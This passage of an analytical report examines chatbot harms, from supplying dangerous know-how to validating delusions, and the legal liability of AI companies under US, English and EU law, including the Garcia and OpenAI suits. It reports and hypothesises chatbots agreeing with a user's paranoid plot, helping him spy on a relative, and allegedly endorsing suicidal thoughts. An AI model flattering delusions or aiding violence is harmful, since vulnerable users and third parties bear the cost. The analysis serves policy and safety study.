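| Kindly questions whether there is a plot, then explains how to get in so that he can put his mind at rest | Supplied | Challenges the belief but helps with part of the plan |
| Gives a standard refusal and nothing else | Withheld | Leaves both as they were |
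| Declines to help with the phone, doubts the plot, and asks whether he is safe and whom he could call | Withheld | Challenges both |

The first reply would count as a success for the cyber filter because the dangerous information never reached him, but he would still go to his brother's house on Saturday, now with the chatbot's support. The second reply is warm and accurate, and someone grading only its handling of the delusion might approve it, but it gives him the means to spy on his brother.

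Anthropic found milder versions of both mistakes in Fable 5.1. Some replies discouraged self-harm and pointed the user to human support, but also validated the user's fears about seeking help. In a test about illegal drugs, the model refused to give a dose but then added practical details about safer injection. Many such replies were meant to reduce harm, and Anthropic deliberately grades them strictly. They still show that a single reply can satisfy one safeguard and fail another.

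The standard refusal prevents the uplift, but it ends the conversation while a frightened man still has his plan. He might ask another chatbot, or decide that the company is part of the plot he fears. OpenAI's approach to distress is better here because it trains the model to continue the conversation.

Two good safeguards could interfere with each other. Anthropic's cyber filter hands a blocked request to an older model that is less capable of hacking, while OpenAI's routing sends a distressed user to a model that handles distress better. In a product with both, the man's question about the phone could trigger the cyber filter and move him away from the model best able to help him, just as he says what he plans to do.

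Separate test scores wouldn't show how often both safeguards work in the same reply. If 90% of replies withhold dangerous information and 80% avoid endorsing the user's false belief, the share that does both could be anywhere from 70% to 80%. A company should therefore write test conversations that trigger both safeguards and grade every reply on both counts.

### Alerting the police or relatives

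Alerting someone outside the conversation can help with either channel. A police officer or a parent may be able to stop an attack whether the chatbot supplied the method, strengthened the motive or did neither.

The British Columbia shooting in February 2026 put pressure on OpenAI to alert the police more readily. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that the company had banned the suspect's account in June 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for not alerting the police at the time of the ban, according to the German broadcaster DW.

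When OpenAI banned the account, human reviewers had looked for credible and imminent planning and found none. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer an account, and mental health and behavioral experts help assess difficult cases. OpenAI would have referred this account under the new criteria.

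OpenAI had begun revising the criteria several months before the letter. If the new rules were in place before the shooting, rechecking old bans against them might have identified this account in time. OpenAI also didn't find the suspect's second account until the suspect's name became public. O'Leary promised better detection of people who return after a ban, regular reviews of the thresholds for flagging violence, and direct contacts with the Canadian police.

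More flexible criteria will also produce more false alarms. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February. Suppose 90 of them are planning an attack, and an automated system flags 72 of those along with 90,000 harmless users. If human reviewers refer 60 of the 72 and dismiss 99% of the harmless users, the police receive 960 referrals, and one in 16 is real. If looser criteria lead reviewers to refer all 72 but dismiss only 98% of the harmless users, the police receive 12 more real cases and 900 more false ones. Apart from the ChatGPT user count, these numbers are invented, but a similar imbalance is likely because real attackers are rare.

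Whether 900 false alarms are acceptable in order to find 12 real cases depends partly on how the police respond. A phone call may do little harm, but armed officers at the door could endanger someone who is psychotic. The man who thinks his relatives are plotting against him might also take a police visit as proof that people are watching him.

Relatives may be gentler, but they are sometimes part of the problem. The man might have chosen his mother as a trusted contact before he became ill, but he wouldn't now, and an alert to her could make him feel betrayed. Notifying a parent could harm a teenager whose distress comes from that parent. Trusted contacts also can't help people who never name one.

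Alerts also reduce privacy. Before a company refers anyone to the police, employees may have to read conversations that the user thought were private, and most of those users will be harmless. If people learn that a chatbot may report them, some will stop telling it about violent or suicidal thoughts and will miss any help its reply might have given.

Automated monitoring can reduce how much privacy businesses give up. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* describes a system that looks for misuse on the customer's own cloud, so Anthropic doesn't keep the data. Automated monitoring is better suited to detecting cyberattacks than to judging whether a particular person is about to hurt someone, which probably still requires a human to read what they wrote.

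OpenAI has promised to work with Canada on transparency about its referrals. The most useful numbers would be how many people it reports, how many of them the police consider dangerous, and how many attackers it had flagged but not reported.

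## Legal responsibility for assistance and for encouragement

A company may face legal action if its chatbot helped an attacker, encouraged one or failed to report one. Criminal law usually punishes helping with a crime and encouraging it in the same way, but American free speech law protects encouragement much more than instructions. Most suits against AI companies rely on product liability and negligence, where the main disputes are whether a chatbot's words are part of its design and whether they caused the harm.

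### Why an accomplice doesn't count as a cause

If one man lends a killer a gun and another urges him to use it, neither of them has killed anyone. Sanford Kadish, a law professor at Berkeley, explained in *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985) that the law needs a separate doctrine for such people because criminal law treats a voluntary act as the choice of the person who performs it, not as an effect of what somebody else did earlier. As Capps describes the resulting rule in a University of Chicago dissertation, a person generally hasn't committed a crime if the harm came about only through another person's voluntary action. Complicity is the doctrine that makes the accomplice guilty of the killer's crime.

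Kadish divided complicity into influencing another person's decision to commit a crime and assisting the act. This is close to the distinction between behavioral influence and capability uplift. Either kind of accomplice can be guilty of the same offense as the person who commits it, but normally has to intend that the crime take place.

Prosecutors don't have to show that the crime would have failed without the accomplice. In *State v. Tally* (1894), an Alabama judge stopped a telegram warning a man that the judge's relatives were coming to kill him. The state's supreme court held that the judge was an accomplice if this made the killing easier, even if the man would have died anyway. Slight encouragement can also be enough for liability. In *Wilcox v. Jeffery* (1951), an English court upheld a magazine owner's conviction for aiding and abetting a saxophonist's illegal concert because he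 attended it and then praised it in print.

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré drew a related distinction in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Someone who threatens, deceives or persuades another person gives them a reason to act, while someone who leaves a door unlocked only gives a burglar an opportunity. We naturally say that a blackmailer made someone steal, but we wouldn't say that of a homeowner who left the door unlocked. On this view, a chatbot that tells a man his mother is plotting against him is closer to causing an attack than one that explains how to pick her lock.

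### When a free choice doesn't end responsibility

The argument assumes that the person who commits the act chooses freely and knows the relevant facts. If someone tricks a nurse into giving a patient poison, the nurse is an innocent agent and the trickster is the murderer. Courts reason similarly about young children, people acting under threat and people too ill to understand what they are doing.

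A company would therefore find it hardest to argue that a user chose freely when its chatbot had influenced a vulnerable user. If a chatbot convinced a man that his brother was about to kill him, his decision to attack would be based on a false belief. But the man in the earlier example already believed in the plot, and the chatbot agreed with him. A court would have to decide whether that agreement made his choice any less free than it already was.

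Negligence law is less protective of people who contribute to harm. A landlord who leaves the locks broken can be liable to a tenant attacked by an intruder, because locks are meant to keep intruders out. But courts have traditionally treated suicide as a choice that breaks the chain of causation between someone's negligence and the death, with exceptions for hospitals and others who have a person in their custody.

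### Instructions, encouragement and the First Amendment

The US Supreme Court set the modern rule on encouragement in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), when it overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. A state may punish someone for advocating a crime only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Months of supportive conversation with a chatbot would rarely meet the imminence requirement, and "directed to" suggests a purpose that a sycophantic chatbot's maker doesn't have.

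Instructions for committing a crime get less First Amendment protection than abstract advocacy of it. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that a murderer had followed. The court held that the book's detailed instructions were a form of assistance, not the abstract advocacy that *Brandenburg* protects. But Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of its summary judgment motion, that it intended to help criminals, and an AI company is unlikely to concede that. Paladin settled before trial, so no jury decided whether the murders would have happened without the book.

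Minnesota's supreme court treated encouragement and assistance differently under the same statute in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014). William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse, had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. State law made it a crime to advise, encourage or assist a suicide. The court struck down the bans on advising and encouraging but upheld the ban on assisting, which it read as covering speech that gives a particular person what they need to carry out the act. It also rejected the state's incitement argument, because suicide itself is not a crime. A lower court then convicted him of assisting the suicide of a man he had given instructions to.

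The U.S. Constitution thus protects persuasion more than instructions, even though persuasion may be closer to causing an act, as Hart and Honoré's theory suggests. The usual justification is that listeners can judge an argument for themselves and hear replies to it, whereas instructions work whether or not anyone agrees with them. That reasoning applies much better to a speech at a rally than to a private conversation with someone who is losing touch with reality and hears no other views.

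Other courts have been readier to punish encouragement. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld Michelle Carter's conviction for involuntary manslaughter. After her boyfriend abandoned a suicide attempt, she told him by phone to resume it and didn't call for help. The court accepted that her pressure had overcome his will, so she had caused his death even though he performed the final act. It also held that the First Amendment didn't protect words that were the means of committing manslaughter. The Massachusetts and Minnesota rulings can be reconciled, since Carter's charge required recklessness and proof that she caused the death, while Minnesota had tried to ban encouragement even when it had no effect.

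English law mostly treats assistance and encouragement alike. The Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offense to do something capable of "encouraging or assisting" a crime, if the person intends to encourage or assist it or believes that the crime will happen. A court can convict even if nobody commits the crime. Under the Suicide Act 1961, as amended, encouraging and assisting suicide carry the same maximum sentence of 14 years, but the prosecution has to prove intention. English prosecutors therefore wouldn't need to decide whether a chatbot's replies were assistance or encouragement, but they would still need to find a person or company with the required state of mind.

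### *Garcia* and the line between design and content

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of her claims to go forward (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, 2025). The judge had to treat Garcia's allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling did not decide whether they were.

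Character Technologies argued that its users have a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. The court agreed that the company could raise its users' rights but was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage." It drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question, raised in an earlier case about social media, of whether any human being has chosen to express something when a company leaves a decision to a language model.

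The court also considered whether the app was a product, since strict liability applies only to products. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, so a reader can't bring a strict liability claim over the content of a novel. The judge decided that Character.AI was a product as far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than "ideas or expressions within the app."

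| Garcia's complaint | Side of the line |
|---|---|
| The app didn't confirm users' ages | Design |
| It had no way to report problems | Design |
| Users couldn't exclude indecent content | Design |
| The company programmed characters with human mannerisms | Design |
| Characters had sexual conversations with her son | Content |
| Characters made remarks about suicide | Content |

The court didn't throw out the allegations about content, reasoning that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects.

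The line between content and design doesn't match the distinction between uplift and influence. A chatbot's answer about ammunition is content, but the lack of a filter for such questions could be a design defect. Agreeing with a user's delusion is also content, but training the chatbot on users' approval is a design choice. So a plaintiff harmed either way has the same incentive to focus the complaint on missing safeguards and say as little as possible about particular sentences.

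In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor who follows internet cases, argues that the app's design can't be separated from its speech, because nobody can discuss its defects without discussing what it says, and designing an app is itself expression. He also calls the court plainly wrong on speech. In his view, words strung together are speech, and the question is who is speaking. He cites an Illinois ruling that rejected similar claims about the game Roblox on First Amendment grounds. FIRE, a free speech group, also criticizes the court's analysis, which it considers cursory, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

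As with the companion-chatbot laws, the objection that design and content overlap is weaker for features such as age checks than for flattery. Goldman, however, doubts that the Constitution allows the government to require age checks.

On negligence, the court accepted the theory that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it has a duty under Florida law to take precautions. It found no authority for Garcia's narrower theory that controlling the app gave the company a duty like the one a hospital owes a patient in its custody. Her claim for failure to warn also survived, because she alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers. The court dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

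Garcia had also sued Google, which had employed the app's founders and supplied computing services to the company. The court ruled that she could try to prove Google was liable as the maker of a component. Goldman worries that this reasoning could make any developer that licenses a model strictly liable for what others build with it. Such liability could make developers more careful about companion apps, but it could also discourage them from licensing their models at all.

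None of these questions reached a jury. The parties told the court on January 7, 2026, that they had settled, and the court dismissed and closed the case, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida about a dispute over lawyers' fees. Other judges can find the 2025 ruling persuasive, but it doesn't bind them.

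### Section 230 and whose words they are

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A search engine that links to a bomb-making manual can usually rely on this protection. But the statute doesn't protect a company from liability for content that the company created, even in part, and a chatbot writes its own sentences. A company's argument that the user's prompt and the training data supplied the information would be weak when the model composes a plan for one person.

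Section 230 is also awkward to combine with a free speech defense, because Section 230 works best if the words are somebody else's and a free speech defense works best if they are the company's own. Goldman notes that the defendants in *Garcia* relied on listeners' rights, which let them avoid taking a position on who was publishing the content.

Congress could settle some of this. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025. The bill would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims of chatbot harms sue developers. But Congress can't remove First Amendment protection by statute, so courts would still have to decide how far that protection covers a chatbot's output.

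### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

In February 2026 a California judge agreed to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raine family's. The judge recommended that one San Francisco court handle them all, and paused them until a trial judge took over (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam Raine's father and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another suit, opposed it. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or had harmed anyone.

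The lawyers who asked for coordination attribute the harm mainly to design: a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy and constant availability. The allegations also include uplift. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists telling people how to harm themselves, as well as reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts. In the Raine case, the parents argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). That test suits a case involving both uplift and influence because a court can apply it without deciding which kind of reply was unsafe.

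Some of the suits rely on criminal law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) tallies the claims in eight of the cases. Four allege a violation of California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one of those four also alleges manslaughter. These are civil claims of "negligence per se," in which breaking a safety law counts as carelessness, and nobody has charged OpenAI with those crimes.

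The statute's requirement that a person act "deliberately" will be an obstacle to liability. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit over the suicide of a young man who had been listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music, partly because the musicians hadn't intended his death. A chatbot's replies are more personal than a song because they respond to what one user has just disclosed. That difference concerns the effect of the words, but the statute also requires a particular state of mind.

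In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits that it expected to join the coordinated cases. One is over the death of a 15-year-old. According to the group, ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that persuaded him death was freedom. If that is accurate, the suit is almost entirely about influence, and it will test whether a plaintiff can win without alleging practical help.

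Two other rulings from April 2026 were also preliminary. A federal suit on behalf of Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate is separate from the California suit over the same deaths, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal suit because the two suits didn't overlap enough, Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

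In the other case, a woman said that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs. An order like this can protect someone before a court decides what the chatbot contributed. It also gives a plaintiff the kind of evidence that Suzanne Adams' estate says OpenAI withheld.

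Juries have already accepted the argument that social media companies can be liable for how they design their products. Martin reports that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to children who used their services. Those platforms mostly show users what other people have posted, so the verdict doesn't settle how a court should treat text that a company's own model writes.

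### Florida's criminal investigation and civil suit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, began a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 over the Florida State University shooting. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), his office cites the state's rule on accomplices, under which anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. The rule covers both assistance and encouragement. The state subpoenaed OpenAI's organizational charts and its policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes.

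Uthmeier said that prosecutors would charge ChatGPT with murder if it were a person. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) quotes him as saying that such a person would be a principal in the first degree. His argument omits the requirement in Florida's standard jury instructions that an accomplice have a conscious intent that the crime be done. A gun shop clerk who answered the same questions without suspecting anything would not be guilty of any crime, so a person who gave ChatGPT's answers might also be acquitted.

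ChatGPT isn't a person, so prosecutors would have to show that the company had the intent. American law can hold a corporation criminally responsible for what its employees do in the course of their work, but no employee took part in the conversation. Uthmeier told reporters that his office would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what," according to NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, and acknowledged that OpenAI's criminal liability was uncertain. The last of these concerns negligence. Prosecutors could charge manslaughter by culpable negligence, which doesn't require an intent to kill, but they would then have to prove that the company's conduct caused the deaths.

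The state's civil suit avoids some of these problems. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, alleging negligence, unfair trade practices, public nuisance and product liability violations. WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* reports that Uthmeier wants money and changes to ChatGPT, including more parental control and police alerts about users planning violence. The state could file the suit without a court first accepting any of its account.

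The eight states that sued in October have an even simpler theory. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix, concerns unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe. A state can often win penalties for deceptive claims without proving that the claims led to any particular death. It could therefore cite dangerous medical advice, help with violence and reinforced delusions in one complaint without working out how much each contributed to the harm.

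### Proving that the chatbot made a difference

An individual plaintiff has a harder task, because to win damages for negligence or a defective product, they normally have to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the company's carelessness or the defect. The company will argue that the user would have found the same information elsewhere (in an uplift case) or would have acted anyway (in an influence case).

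| Legal route | Does it matter that the harm would have happened anyway? | State of mind the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal complicity | Usually not | Normally intent |
| Civil aiding and abetting, as applied in *Garcia* | The help must be a substantial factor | Actual knowledge of the wrongdoing |
| Negligence | Yes | None, but the risk must be foreseeable |
| Strict product liability | Yes | None |
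| State suit over deceptive claims | Often not | Varies by state |

When a route to liability makes causation easy to prove, it therefore tends to make state of mind hard to prove, and vice versa. OpenAI's statement that the answers the Florida shooter received were available from public sources would be a good reply to a claim for damages but a poor one to a charge of complicity, because the court in *State v. Tally* held that it didn't matter whether the victim would have died anyway. The legal philosopher John Gardner raises the underlying moral question of what people should do about wrongs that will occur no matter what they do. Most of us would still blame someone who knowingly handed a murderer a weapon, even if the murderer could have taken an identical one from the same shop.

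Statistics from uplift trials could help with causation, though only if the effect is large. Suppose a model multiplies people's success by U. Of every U successes with the model, one would have happened without it, so the chance that the model was necessary for any given success is

(U − 1) / U

Civil plaintiffs have to show that causation is more likely than not, so U must be greater than 2. For the same reason, a federal appeals court in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995) required evidence that a drug parents blamed for birth defects had more than doubled the risk. The laboratory trial's best estimate of 1.42 gives a 30% probability of causation, which isn't enough. The 4.16 from written biology problems gives 76%. Both are averages, so neither would describe a particular attacker.

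The same arithmetic applies to influence. In the earlier invented example, an overly agreeable chatbot doubled the number of mental health crises among its users, from 500,000 to a million. The probability that it caused any one of them is exactly 50%, just short of the civil standard. If the plaintiffs had only those statistics, all million people could sue and lose, even though the company's chatbot caused half of the crises.

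Evidence about the individual case, such as what a search engine returns for the same questions or the date of Chail's crossbow purchase, can change those odds. But the plaintiff has the burden of proof, so the company wins when causation is unknown, as it is for most of the deaths and shootings in the earlier comparison of cases.

A claim for failure to warn adds another step to proving causation. Garcia would have had to persuade a jury that she would have seen a warning and acted on it. Warning the user makes no sense when the user is the attacker, so the widow suing over the Florida shooting instead alleges, Martin reports, that ChatGPT should have had a way to let someone know that the police might need to investigate.

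OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She has replied that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI's claim that it couldn't have known would be weaker in the British Columbia case, where it had flagged and closed the account. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's supreme court held that a therapist who recognizes that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A court could ask whether reading and flagging conversations that suggest such a danger gives a chatbot company a similar duty, even though it isn't a therapist. Companies might respond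 to such a duty by monitoring conversations less.

### What a company would have to know

Intent is the biggest obstacle to treating an AI company as an accomplice. OpenAI has no reason to want a customer to kill someone. Even if an executive knew that a few users in every million would become violent, that wouldn't be the same as intending a particular crime.

Civil law can require less. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided terrorists by letting them use the same service as everyone else. In *Garcia*, the court distinguished Google's services, which it said were tailored to Character Technologies. It allowed Garcia to argue that Google knew the app was defective because Google employees had studied the dangers of similar models. Goldman objects that Google may have believed someone had fixed the problem, and so lacked the necessary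 knowledge. OpenAI's ordinary users are in much the same position as Twitter's, so *Taamneh* should help OpenAI against claims that it aided an attacker.

Lawmakers could respond by lowering the criminal standard. In a later paper, Kadish asked whether someone could ever be criminally liable for recklessly aiding or encouraging another person's crime. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A company might be reckless if it released a chatbot after its own tests showed that the chatbot endorsed violent plans. But shops, publishers and phone companies also know that some customers will do harm. Lawmakers would need to limit the rule to risks that a company could have reduced at reasonable cost, which would make it much like negligence with criminal penalties.

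### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly includes software and AI systems, so European plaintiffs won't have to argue about whether an app can be a product. A company can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect, and courts must consider its foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is meant for.

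The directive covers death, physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health." A man whose delusions worsened over months of conversation could therefore seek compensation even if he never attacked anyone, as long as a doctor could identify an illness. Someone who merely became lonelier or more irritable probably couldn't.

It also makes causation easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the plaintiff may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it unless the company rebuts it. This could help someone who can't explain why a model flattered them, though a company could reply that the uncertainty is about the user's mind, not the technology.

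A third party's free choice won't reduce the company's liability to a victim if a defect in the product also caused the harm. A person wounded in an attack could rely on that rule, but would first have to persuade a court that a chatbot is defective when it gives a stranger truthful information. The outcome may depend on whether the chatbot had the safeguards the public could reasonably expect.

The distinction between design and content may also matter in Europe. The directive's recitals exclude information from the definition of a product and give the content of e-books as an example. In a 2021 case under the old rules, the EU's top court held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper defective. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. OpenAI could compare a bad answer about medication to that column. A plaintiff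 could reply that a chatbot, unlike the newspaper, produces its advice through software that the directive covers and adapts it to the person asking.

Older versions of a chatbot will stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification can count as a new product, even if the company makes it through a software update. If an update under the company's control causes a defect, the company can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after release. If a European company released an update next spring like the one OpenAI made to GPT-4o in April 2025, a user who became ill because of it could sue over the update itself.
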